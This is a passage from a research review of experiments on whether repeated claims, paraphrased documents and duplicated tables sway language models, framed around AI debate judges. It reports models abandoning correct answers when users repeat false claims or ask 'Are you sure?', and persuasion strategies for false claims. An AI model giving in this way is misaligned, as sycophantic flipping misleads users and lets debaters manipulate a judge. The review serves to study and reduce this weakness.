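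Bouleimen and colleagues classify the four models differently. In their interpretation, Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most, while Qwen shows a mere exposure effect, because all its ratings rose and importance rose more than truth. They classify Llama as showing a small illusory truth effect and an "inverted" exposure effect, and GPT-5-nano as showing no effect on truth. Llama's classification is uncertain, because at the higher temperature its drop in sentiment remained significant but its drops in importance and interest did not.

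The researchers also suggest that how susceptible a model is depends more on training decisions than on its size or family. That may be right, but their experiment can't show it, because it includes only one model from each of four families, and those models differ in size, training data and training method.

### Whether Gemma's effect is specific to truth

Gemma's label depends on comparing a gain of 0.977 in truth with a gain of 0.607 in importance. But the simple regression gives a different impression. These are its estimates for Gemma and Qwen at the higher temperature, with 4 as the midpoint because the scale now runs to 7:

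| Scale | Gemma offset | Gemma tilt | Qwen offset | Qwen tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.868 | −0.365 | 0.910 | −0.225 |
| Importance | 0.882 | −0.550 | 1.003 | −0.216 |
| Sentiment | 0.593 | −0.158 | 0.451 | −0.039 |
| Interest | 0.348 | −0.352 | 0.642 | −0.115 |

For a claim that starts at the midpoint, repetition raises Gemma's ratings of truth and importance by practically the same amount. The two analyses disagree because Gemma's ratings of new claims start in different places. At this temperature, new claims averaged 3.78 for truth and 4.52 for importance. Since Gemma's tilts are negative, a higher start means a smaller gain. Putting those averages into the formula gives

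truth: 0.868 − 0.365 × (3.78 − 4) = 0.95

importance: 0.882 − 0.550 × (4.52 − 4) = 0.60

These figures nearly match the adjusted differences at the same temperature, 0.963 and 0.576. So almost all of the gap between truth and importance comes from their different starting ratings. If importance had also started at 3.78, the formula would predict a gain of about 1.00, slightly more than for truth.

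Repetition made no significant difference to Gemma's ratings of truth or importance for a subset of ten statements of opinion, such as "Slavery is evil". On the full set of statements, the two ratings moved together. This pattern also suggests that the effect of repetition isn't specific to truth.

Repetition raised some ratings more than others in both models. Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its interest ratings, even from the same starting point. Qwen's truth ratings rose by 0.48 points more than its interest ratings and 0.63 points more than its sentiment ratings. Because both models show large gains in truth and importance and smaller gains on the other scales, it is hard to justify calling one model's pattern illusory truth and the other's mere exposure. A point on a truth scale also may not be equivalent to a point on an importance scale. This problem affects Griffin and colleagues'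 conclusion about GPT-3 less, because GPT-3's ratings on the other scales showed no average gain.

The distinction matters less for a judge than for a psychologist, because if repetition raises truth ratings, a debater can exploit that whether or not importance ratings rise too. The negative tilt may be more worrying. Under Gemma's truth estimates, a claim that starts at 2 ("probably false") rises to 3.6, while one that starts at 6 ("probably true") rises only to 6.1. The gap shrinks from 4 points to about 2.5, so repeating both claims equally often would still make the judge worse at telling them apart.

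Part of this compression could be an artefact, because random error in the ratings of new claims flattens the fitted line and claims near the top of the scale have little room to rise. Neither seems to explain most of it, since GPT-5-nano's truth tilt was 0.001 in the same experiment and excluding claims initially rated above 6 barely changed the estimates.

Studies of people disagree about which statements gain the most perceived truth from repetition. Griffin and colleagues' participants raised their ratings more for statements that had seemed less true. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (2019), Fazio, Rand and Pennycook found equal gains. The more recent experiment on knowledge and fluency found a smaller effect for implausible falsehoods.

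### What else the feeds may have changed

The models had also acted on the old claims, so repetition wasn't the only difference between those and the new ones. In a sample conversation from Bouleimen and colleagues, the repeated claim is that a few women can see more colours than other people. The model does nothing with it in the first three feeds, reshares it in each of the last two, and then rates it 5, "possibly true". A high rating might therefore reflect consistency with the model's own two endorsements rather than the claim's five appearances in the feed. Comparing claims that a model reshared with claims that it left alone would help separate these explanations, and a version of the task in which the model only reads would separate them more cleanly.

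The experiment also compares only five appearances with none, so it doesn't show whether most of the rise in truth ratings came from the first appearance or whether each one added something. The tweets that appeared once could have answered this, but the models didn't rate them afterwards. In Hassan and Barber's study, about half of the total rise in participants' ratings came from the first of 27 showings. If Gemma and Qwen behaved similarly, much of their one-point rise would come from the first appearance, and a debater would gain less from stating a claim a fifth time than that figure suggests.

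The surrounding tweets affected a claim's rating about as much as the claim's own content did. Differences between sets of feeds accounted for 25.3% of the variance in ratings, and differences between statements accounted for 24.3%. In an analysis of the three open models, the standard deviation between sets of feeds was 1.0 point, about the size of the average repetition effect in Gemma and Qwen. The design doesn't show which features of the feeds moved the ratings. Researchers who test one repeated claim in one context could easily mistake such a shift for a repetition effect, or miss a real effect because the context moved the rating in the opposite direction.

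Rerunning the same prompt doesn't solve this problem. The researchers found practically identical ratings across their three runs, even at the higher temperature, so the reruns added almost no information. But their main analysis counts each run separately, which makes its results look more certain than they are. The simple regression treats each statement as one data point and gives an interval of 0.64 to 1.09 for Gemma's truth offset. This interval is a better guide to what another set of statements might show, and the effect is still substantial.

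Role-play is the biggest obstacle to applying these results to judges. A model that has just spent five turns as a Twitter user may stay in that role when it rates the claims, and playing the role convincingly might well include acting somewhat gullible. Judges are usually instructed to assess accuracy or quality. In people, having that focus when first reading a claim weakens or removes the effect of repetition, but the social media experiment had no equivalent condition.

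Both experiments repeat claims in the context, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas repetition in training data alters them. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training four Qwen2.5 models on texts that stated either a fact or a false alternative, such as 1922 for the end of the First World War. The models preferred the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases when 10% of the texts were false, in 27 to 33% when half were, and in more than 55% when at least 90% were. Such training is designed to teach models which answer is more common in the text, so the result is weak evidence about whether a finished model will believe a debater who repeats a claim.

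### Larger and reasoning models

Neither rating experiment included a model near the current frontier, and larger surveys of bias in language models have mostly left out the illusory truth effect. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, analysed 2.8 million responses from 45 models for eight biases, none of which concerns repetition. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested two models with 70 billion parameters or more, along with GPT-4o-mini. One of their four families of bias covers cases where the form of information distorts judgement regardless of content. Repetition would fit in that family, but the test for it measures whether a model's choice depends on the order of the options.

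The human results can't simply stand in for the missing evidence on models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models, increasing how much they could reason before answering. Like people, the models showed anchoring, a pull towards a number they had seen earlier. But the framing effect, in which people's appetite for risk depends on whether a choice is worded as a gain or a loss, was reliably reversed. Confirmation bias and loss aversion were also reversed in all seven models, although five test items for each bias were too few to establish this firmly. A bias that is robust in people may therefore be absent or reversed in a model that reasons.

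Some indirect evidence suggests that reasoning models are harder to convince. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) measured how often models judge messages to be truthful, whether or not they are, and found that reasoning models did so less often than other models. But a repetition effect is the difference between ratings of repeated and new claims, so a generally sceptical model could still show one.

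GPT-5-nano may be the only reasoning model to have completed a direct test. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of translation and grammar, lists it as a model that reasons by default, but Bouleimen and colleagues don't say which setting they used. In a pilot, they also tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained explicitly for reasoning, but dropped it because its reasoning was so long that its answers exceeded the token limit. If GPT-5-nano was reasoning, that could explain why repetition left its truth ratings unchanged, but so could its training or its maker's safeguards. Running the same feeds through one model with reasoning switched on and then off would separate the effect of reasoning from the other two.

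## Repeated documents against independent evidence and better sources

A debate judge has to choose between competing claims. The rating experiments didn't test this, because no text in them argued against the repeated claim. Closer to the judge's task is research on *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches for documents relevant to a question and places them in a language model's context before the model answers. The documents often conflict, and some only repeat others.

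Earlier studies found that models tend to side with the majority of the documents. One of them, *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), varied the amount of evidence and the share of it that conflicted. Siding with the majority is reasonable if the documents are independent. But the majority side also has more text in the context, so a model that only responds to repeated text would behave the same way. Experiments in two papers from January 2026, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade) and *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert), help distinguish these explanations.

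### Paraphrases against distinct documents

Naphade studied how models respond to groups of documents. Previous work, such as *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* by Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), had compared documents in pairs, one for each side. Naphade's data set, GroupQA, contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?", and 15,058 documents. GPT-4o wrote the questions. For each one, Naphade ran one Google search for the "yes" answer and one for the "no" answer, and kept the paragraph from each page that best matched the question. Two language models labelled which side each document supported. The average question has 4.5 documents for "yes" and 4.7 for "no", and the average paragraph has 384 words.

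In the main test, the models first answered a question without any documents. They then read up to ten documents that all opposed their answer. In one condition these were distinct web documents, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document, which a GPT-4o model had rewritten with instructions to keep the meaning and vary the wording. Naphade recorded how often the answer flipped and, where it did, how many documents that took on average:

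| Model | Flip rate, distinct | Flip rate, paraphrased | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

(Naphade doesn't spell out "Gemini-2.5-FL", which could be Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite.)

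Paraphrases flipped more answers than independent documents did in all four models, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Independent documents should sway a sound judge more, because they may add evidence and rewording a document adds none. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect and concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus.

The gaps are based on only 200 questions and have no reported margins of error. If the two conditions were separate samples, a gap of seven points would be about one and a half standard errors, and only Gemini's gap of 12 points would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Using the same questions in both conditions would make the comparison more precise. It is somewhat reassuring that the gap is in the same direction for all four models, but they share questions and documents, so their results aren't independent.

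In Llama-3.1-70B, one or two distinct documents flipped more answers than one or two paraphrases, and paraphrases flipped more only as the number of documents grew. Repetition can't explain the gap at one document, because neither condition repeats anything at that point. That gap has to come from a difference between an original text and a paraphrase.

Ross, Koopman and colleagues (2026) found a difference of this kind in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. They asked four small models questions about fictional events and gave them a document containing the answer. All four models were 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate with a paraphrase than with the original, so the paraphrases had evidently lost something. If Naphade's paraphrases had the same weakness, repetition more than made up for it.

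The averages in the last two columns of the table may be misleading evidence that paraphrases work more slowly, because they leave out every question on which the answer never flipped. Suppose paraphrases flipped all the answers that distinct documents flipped in Llama, just as quickly, and another 7% that distinct documents never flipped. If those extra answers took about five paraphrases each, the average would rise from 1.27 to 1.67, as observed. The curves for each number of documents are therefore better evidence for the crossover.

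Model size offered little protection. Llama-3.1-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1-8B, but its flip rate with paraphrases was only seven points lower. Naphade concludes that larger models stick more firmly to their initial answers, partly because the probability of "yes" shifted by an average of 0.007 for Llama and 0.075 for DeepSeek. These figures are so close to the change in each model's average probability (from 0.681 to 0.688 for Llama and from 0.551 to 0.629 for DeepSeek) that they may be net changes. Shifts towards "yes" and towards "no" cancel out in a net change, so it is a poor measure of how far individual answers moved.

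### Whether the documents themselves explain the gap

The most serious problem with the comparison is a shortage of distinct documents. The models read up to ten documents, but the average question has fewer than five distinct ones on either side, while GPT-4o can always write more paraphrases. Naphade doesn't explain how the test handled this shortage. If the distinct sets stopped growing, the test compared ten paraphrases with four or five distinct documents. That alone might produce the crossover, because the distinct documents would lead at first and then level off while the paraphrases kept accumulating.

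Document quality is another possible explanation. The labelling models rated 75% of the documents as weak, and Naphade didn't use these ratings in the experiments because they were too subjective. One question is whether the diamond industry helps the economies of mining regions. One document on the "no" side is just a reference to a journal article about diamond mining and rice farming in Liberia. It adds to the document count but contributes almost no argument. Ten versions of a strong document might well beat one strong document followed by several like this.

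How much this matters depends on how Naphade chose the document to paraphrase, which is unclear. If the choice was random, quality should, if anything, favour the distinct documents, because a set of several is more likely to include a persuasive one. If Naphade chose the document that best matched the question, the paraphrases would have an unfair advantage. Ross and colleagues report that relevance to the question was the main thing that made documents convincing in Wan, Wallace and Klein's experiments, and that signs of a credible source hardly mattered.

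The paraphraser's style could also play a part. GPT-4o writes fluent, complete paragraphs, while text cut from web pages contains stray headings and fragments. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred passages written by language models. But a more convincing style should have helped even with a single document, and with Llama, one paraphrase did worse than one original. So style probably isn't the main cause, unless it matters more as the paraphrases accumulate. Having GPT-4o rewrite the distinct documents too would remove the difference in style, and adding a condition with exact copies would show whether the rewording matters.

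"Distinct" documents aren't necessarily independent, since two differently worded web pages may draw on the same press release. Naphade removed dates and the names of sources, so the models had little chance to detect a shared source. GroupQA therefore tests whether varied text persuades more than reworded text, which is only a rough proxy for the value of a second independent source.

Repetition matters much less when nothing in the context conflicts and the model has no answer of its own. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% of questions correctly when given one document, 72.1% with five copies of it and 71.6% with five paraphrases. So the advantage of paraphrases in GroupQA doesn't hold in every setting. With five documents of different genres, such as a news report and a blog post, the model answered 87.8% correctly.

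This result doesn't show that models give weight to independent confirmation either, because most of the gain could come from having one document in the set that is easy to answer from. The sets of five always included an encyclopedia entry, and the same model answered about 85% correctly from an encyclopedia entry alone, compared with 62% from a social media post.

### When both sides have documents

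A debate judge hears both sides, so the most relevant GroupQA test is the one where the context already contained one document for "yes" and one for "no". Additional documents then flipped far fewer answers. In Llama-3.1-70B, extra paraphrases also lost influence sooner than distinct documents did, which reverses the earlier result. The smaller models were less consistent, and paraphrases still had the larger effect in some tests.

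Naphade suggests that an explicit conflict makes models discount redundant text. A simpler possibility is that two documents on opposite sides anchor the answer, so anything added later has less effect, especially the weaker paraphrases. The flip rates of around 70% occurred when models read only one side, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. When the models read all of a question's documents, for and against, only 10 to 22% of their answers flipped.

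The same full sets show that agreement with the majority is weak evidence that models go by the number of documents. Llama's answers matched the majority of the documents 69% of the time. But only 12% of its answers changed when it was given the documents, so at least 57% must have matched the majority before that.

Llama was also 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the document supporting that answer came before the opposing one. Experimenters who add repeated text to one side of a debate therefore have to vary where that text appears.

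Naphade reports that step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. However, Naphade asked the models to reason only after they had answered, so the result shows that they seldom revised an answer they had already given. A judge that reasons before its verdict might behave differently.

Llama was poor at identifying which documents had influenced its answers. Naphade asked it to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then checked by removing each document in turn. Llama was right on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine documents. That is better than chance, but not accurate enough for anyone to rely on Llama's account of whether repetition swayed it.

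### Repeated tables and named sources

Schuster and colleagues avoided most of the problems with document quality by using invented facts and documents that differed in only one entry. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. Each model read two tables about a fictional person, organisation or other entity. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, and the model had to choose between the dates by answering A or B. The model had no memory of Sarah Kim to rely on, and neither table contained a better argument.

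To measure how much a source matters, the researchers asked each question with and without sources above the tables. They defined a model's *source preference* as

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Here P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A, rescaled so that A and B sum to one. Suppose a model gives the 1986 date 50% when neither table has a source. If the researchers attribute the 1986 table to a civil registry and the 1987 table to a social media user, and the probability rises to 65%, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this measure over 7,440 pairs of tables, showing each pair in both orders because many models favour a table for its position.

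Most models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, with government agencies ranked highest. The researchers then tested whether more documents on the social media side could overcome this preference. In the example, a second copy of the user's table might lower the probability of the registry's date from 65% to 35%. The source preference would then fall from 15 to −15, a shift of 30 points.

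They strengthened the social media side in three ways. Two users each had their own copy of the table, or both users appeared in the heading of a single table, or one user's table appeared twice. These are the average shifts in percentage points:

| | One table | Two identical tables |
|---|---|---|
| One social media user | 0 (starting point) | 30.04 |
| Two social media users | 6.17 | 33.90 |

Adding a second table shifted the models by 30 points when there was one user and by 28 when there were two. Adding a second user shifted them by only 6 points when there was one table and by 4 when there were two. With two tables, all 13 models came to favour the social media side, even when a single user had supplied both copies. With two users above one table, they still preferred the government.

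This is close to the opposite of what the evidence warrants. By Bayes' rule, a second copy from the same user adds nothing. A second user adds something if they checked the date independently, though how much is debatable, since two strangers who post the same 12-row table probably copied it from somewhere. Even if the second user deserved no weight, the 30-point shift for a repeat from the same user would still be a mistake.

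One weakness is that a second username takes up only a few words in a heading, while a second table takes up a third of the context. Models might overlook the extra name, and might respond more if, say, the prompt stated in a full sentence that two people had confirmed the date. Overlooking the name would explain the small effect of a second user, but not the large effect of a second table.

Sources still had some influence. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side had a source, which suggests that naming the government as a source slightly reduced the effect.

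The models had to answer without reasoning and couldn't decline, though declining might be the best response to two equally plausible tables. In a separate test, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". When the tables had no sources, Qwen2.5-32B gave this option an average probability of 59%, while the three OLMo-2 models gave it 1% or less. The researchers didn't offer the option with repeated tables, so some of the models that followed the repeated table might have declined if they could. Debate judges usually have to pick a side too, but many can reason first.

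### More words or more items

A second table makes the date appear more often and also adds an item to the list of documents. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested the effect of the number of items separately. They presented four 40-word passages from one document either as a single record or as four records, with the same words in the same order. In four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points.

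The researchers also measured the effect of giving the models all four passages in one record instead of only one passage. In seven of eight comparisons, this extra content moved the models less than splitting did. A judge that behaved this way would be swayed more by dividing an argument into four numbered points than by quadrupling its content.

Part of the effect came from the extra headings and labels that four records need. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions six slots and exactly the same length, and varied only whether the text filled one slot or four, the effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. It stayed positive in all 16 comparisons, though four were too uncertain to rule out zero. So the models seem to give some weight to the number of items, regardless of length.

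The pattern is less stable when the records are reworded. Liu and colleagues wrote four records in different genres that all restated the same facts from an advertising campaign. Splitting them into separate slots raised support for the product by 10 to 27 points in three models but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. With four records from independent sources, Qwen3-8B's support rose by 41 points in one order and fell by 50 points in the reverse order, so testing this model with only one order could give a misleading result.

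### Newer models and labelled evidence

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, included several much newer models and found a different pattern. They wrote 500 short fictional cases. In each, a trusted record gives the morning state of something, such as which cabinet holds a binder, and later messages report a different state. The model must decide which state the evidence better supports for the afternoon. Every message names the original observation it is based on, so the model can tell when two messages come from the same one.

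The researchers began with one message and changed the case in three steps. The same messenger repeated the report; then a second messenger passed on that same observation in place of the repeat; then the second messenger passed on an independent observation instead. These are the changes, in percentage points, in how often some of the models chose the reported state. Each step starts from the one before:

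| Model | Same messenger repeats | Second messenger, same observation | Second observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 (not significant) | +75.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 (not significant) | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 (not significant) | +42.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 (not significant) | +5.7 | +58.7 |

The independent observation raised support by more than the repeat did in all 11 models with usable results. GPT-5.4 comes close to what a sound judge would do, responding strongly to the independent observation and nearly ignoring the repeat and the second messenger, which add no evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 is much more susceptible to those two changes, which together moved it by 27 points, as much as the independent observation did.

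GPT-6 Sol makes the opposite mistake. Support fell by 23 points when a report was repeated, although repetition is no reason to believe a report less. Repetition also made readers suspicious in Koch and Zerback's newspaper experiment, but the speaker there had something to promote, unlike the messengers in these cases. The models returned only a letter, so we can't tell from their answers why support fell.

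The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether newer models have mostly overcome the problem that Schuster and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues state which observation each message comes from, whereas Schuster and colleagues place identical tables under two usernames, which leaves the origin of each table unclear. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model that ran with reasoning switched off, also hardly responded to the repeated message, which suggests that clear labelling matters at least as much as a model's age. The proprietary models ran on their providers' default settings, so some of them may have reasoned before answering. Giving the newer models the tables from *Whose Facts Win?* would be a better test.

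### Telling or training models to ignore repeats

Schuster and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of repetition with instructions. They asked the models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility, and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the preferences the models had shown without repeats. The largest Llama model was the only clear exception. The instructions worked almost as well without the sentence about repetition, so the models seem to have benefited mainly from the reminder to consider sources.

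Zhang and colleagues tried a similar rule on three Qwen models, telling them that repeated reports of the same evidence don't count as independent support. The models already had almost no tendency to follow repeats, so the rule had little to correct. But it made them respond 19 to 22 points more strongly to an independent observation than the same prompt without the rule. The rule also covered source reliability, evidence quality and the timing of events, so it is unclear which part helped.

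Training worked better than instructions. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, to give the same answer whether or not a table appears twice. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to minimise

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repeat, student without repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repeat, student with repeat)

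D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The target in both terms is the teacher's answer to the prompt without a repeated table. The 0.2 term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary prompts, so it doesn't lose its source preferences. The 0.8 term penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

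Suppose the teacher gives the registry's date 70% without a repeat, and the student gives it 40% once the user's table appears twice. At the start of training, the student is identical to the teacher, so the 0.2 term is zero. The divergence in the 0.8 term is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.18

and the loss is 0.8 × 0.18, or about 0.15. The loss falls as the student's answer to the repeated prompt moves back towards 70%. The researchers then trained the student for another 200 steps on the 0.2 term's comparison alone, to restore more of the original preferences.

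They trained on newspapers and private individuals as sources and tested on government agencies and social media users, with new entities as well. They also gave the trained model the prompt about credibility. These are the averages over seven training runs, in percentage points:

| | Original model | Trained and prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from repetition, government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 |
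| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Shift from repetition, government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The shift caused by repetition fell by almost 80% in both comparisons, on kinds of sources the model hadn't seen in training. The model also lost about a quarter of its preference for a government source over no source. These figures reflect the combined effect of the training and the prompt, so they don't show how much the training would achieve without the prompt.

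The training examples were all exact copies, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicate tables would have worked just as well. The paraphrases in GroupQA would be harder to catch, and nobody has tested whether they sway the trained model.

The method could also teach a model to ignore independent evidence. The student learns that a second matching table should never change its answer, and none of its training examples include a second table from someone who checked the facts independently. After training, the effect of two users with a table each moved closer to that of two users sharing one table. That is an improvement if the users copied each other, but if they didn't, the model may now be giving too little weight to real evidence. A test like the one by Zhang and colleagues, ending with an independent observation, would show which of these the training had produced.

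## Repeated claims and repeated challenges in conversation

In a conversation, users often ask the model to change its answer, which nobody in the prompts for the document tests did. When a user insists for the fourth time that the Earth is flat, the model has read the claim four times, and the user plainly wants it to agree. If it gives in, the cause could be repetition or *deference*, which here means giving the answer that the user seems to want. Researchers often call this sycophancy. The distinction between repetition and deference matters for judges, because a judge has no particular reason to please a debater.

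### Four turns of a false claim

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, tried to talk five models out of correct answers. They took 1,500 questions that GPT-4 could answer and wrote a false claim for each. For example, one claim was that the biblical figure swallowed by a whale was Noah, rather than Jonah. To support each claim, GPT-4 then wrote three logical appeals with invented facts, three credibility appeals citing the speaker's credentials, and three emotional appeals.

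Each conversation lasted up to four turns and opened with the bare claim. In the repetition condition, the user repeated the claim in each later turn, beginning with "I believe". In the other conditions, the user sent a new message in one style in each later turn and then restated the claim. After every turn, the researchers asked the original question again and left this exchange out of the chat history so that it couldn't affect the next turn. They ended the conversation as soon as the model gave the wrong answer.

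By the fourth turn, averaged over the tests, GPT-4 had abandoned 20.7% of its correct answers, ChatGPT 50.1% and Llama-2-7B 78.2%. All three models are now obsolete. In the repetition condition, Xu and colleagues report that the flip rate grew between the first and fourth turns by a factor of 1.44 to 1.68 for ChatGPT, depending on the question set, and by 1.42 to 2.00 for GPT-4.

Each repetition has a smaller effect than these factors suggest. Suppose the first statement flips 20% of answers and the factor is 1.5. The next three statements together then flip another 10%, or about 4% of the remaining answers per turn. Either later statements are much weaker than the first, or the first has already flipped the answers that were easy to flip. GPT-4's rate doubled, but from a low starting point, and the researchers describe the model as "nearly immune to repetition".

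The flip rate also couldn't fall, because each conversation ended at the first wrong answer. A model that changes its answers at random would therefore seem to give in gradually. The experiment had no condition with four neutral messages to measure this effect.

Repetition was never the most effective of the four strategies. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the logical appeal produced the highest flip rate 15 times and the credibility appeal five times. Both appeals also restated the claim every turn, so their advantage over repetition must come from the added text. Believing that text is a different kind of mistake from giving in to repetition, because a real finding from marine paleontology would be evidence about the whale, whereas saying "I believe" a fourth time adds no evidence.

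### The same method on newer models

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Belief Systems?*, rebuilt the test with six newer models and 1,236 yes-or-no questions. The questions covered general knowledge, medical research, and whether short posts were implicitly hateful. These are the average flip rates over the same four strategies:

| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Implicit hate |
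|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.0% | 57.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.5% | 71.8% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1% | 71.2% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.7% | 87.3% | 92.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.1% | 95.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.7% | 98.5% | 95.3% |

Some of these averages are high enough to imply a minimum flip rate for repetition alone. Llama-3.2-3B flipped on an average of 98.5% of the medical questions. Even if the three appeals had flipped every answer, repetition would have had to flip 94% to produce that average. The same calculation gives at least 83% for this model on general knowledge and at least 71% for Llama-3.3-70B on implicit hate. For GPT-4o-mini the minimum is zero, so the calculation doesn't show whether repetition flipped any of its answers.

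Most of this isn't an effect of repetition, though, because a single statement of the claim was often enough. Huang and colleagues counted the turn at which each of 19,075 conversations ended:

| Turn | Conversations that flipped | Share of those still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bare claim) | 7,936 | 42% |
| 2 | 3,773 | 34% |
| 3 | 760 | 10% |
| 4 | 370 | 6% |

About 62% of all flips came at the first turn, before the user had repeated anything. At the second turn, the user either repeated something for the first time or made a first appeal, and these totals combine both cases. GPT-4o-mini made only 19% of its flips at the first turn and 48% at the second.

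The researchers also asked the question once more at the end, without any further persuasion, and almost no answers changed. This partly makes up for the missing control in the original experiment, since it suggests that asking again doesn't change an answer by itself. But this test only covers answers that hadn't changed over the previous four turns.

GPT-4o-mini's lead over the other models is hard to interpret because the researchers tested all six models only on questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered with at least 95% confidence. This removed the questions on which GPT-4o-mini was most likely to waver, but not necessarily those on which the other models were most likely to waver.

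Some of the recorded flips may occur without a change in the model's belief. In one conversation, the question was whether the film *The Terminal* was based on a true story, and the correct answer was "Yes". The user claimed that it was not, and told the model to start its reply with yes or no. GPT-4o-mini replied "No" and then described the refugee whose life inspired the film. This "No" seems to reject the user's claim, but it is also the wrong answer to the original question. The model's later replies also began with "No", and after the fourth turn its answer to the original question changed to "No". In-context copying could produce that change even if the model's belief about the film stayed the same.

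Asking the models for their confidence didn't reliably protect them either. In people, judging a statement's truth on first reading weakens the later effect of repetition. Huang and colleagues tried something loosely similar by having models rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 5. On implicit hate, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 12% to 38% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 39% to 95%. On general knowledge, Mistral-7B's fell from 91% to 55%. The models rated their own answers rather than the user's claim, so this isn't a close test of the human finding.

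### Repetition as a persuasion strategy

In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four models write paragraphs arguing for false claims, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). Each model then acted as the listener for its own paragraphs. The researchers compared a plain request to argue the claim with 11 named strategies. One strategy told the persuader to repeat its key points several times "using different expressions", so it tested paraphrase rather than exact repetition.

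| Model | Success with no strategy | Success with repetition | Rank among the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4% | 55.3% | 1st |
| Falcon-3-7B | 68.1% | 73.1% | 3rd |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0% | 26.0% | 6th |
| GPT-4o | about 19% | about 23% | about 2nd |

The GPT-4o row averages the results for four groups of topics, weighted by group size. In that row, two other strategies are within half a point of second place.

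With 1,919 claims per model, Qwen's gain of 11 points is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. The persuader wrote new text for every strategy, so the paragraphs differed in more than repetition, and a strategy could do poorly because the persuader argued poorly. Ju and colleagues think that Llama's safety training stopped it from arguing false claims well, which might explain why repetition didn't help there. The instructions for the fluency effect, the strategy that did best for Falcon and GPT-4o, called for clear and rhythmic language but also included repeating the key message if necessary, so the ranking doesn't cleanly separate repetition from the other strategies.

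Copying could again explain this result. The listener answered with a word such as "Paris", which a repetitive paragraph contains many times. In a related test without named strategies, persuasion succeeded less often when the researchers reworded the question. A real change in belief should have carried over to the new wording.

According to the paper's abstract, models left to themselves mostly use "repetitive strategies", which seems to mean that they keep returning to the same few strategies, not that they repeat their claims. GPT-4o labelled the main strategy in each of the 1,919 paragraphs and chose repetition for only 19: nine by Llama, nine by Qwen, one by GPT-4o itself and none by Falcon.

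The researchers then trained the three open models on pairs of successful and failed attempts. Repetition became more common but stayed rare, rising from 9 paragraphs to 33 for Qwen and from 9 to 24 for Llama. This is a small piece of evidence on whether rewarding persuasion teaches a model to repeat itself. The counts probably understate the change, because each paragraph got only one label, and a paragraph labelled as something else could also contain repetition. The training was also short, just one pass through the data.

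### Asking "Are you sure?"

A user can also challenge an answer without making a claim. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, gave GPT-3.5 the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They then asked "Are you sure?" after each answer, for ten rounds. Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 45% after the first challenge and changed little after that.

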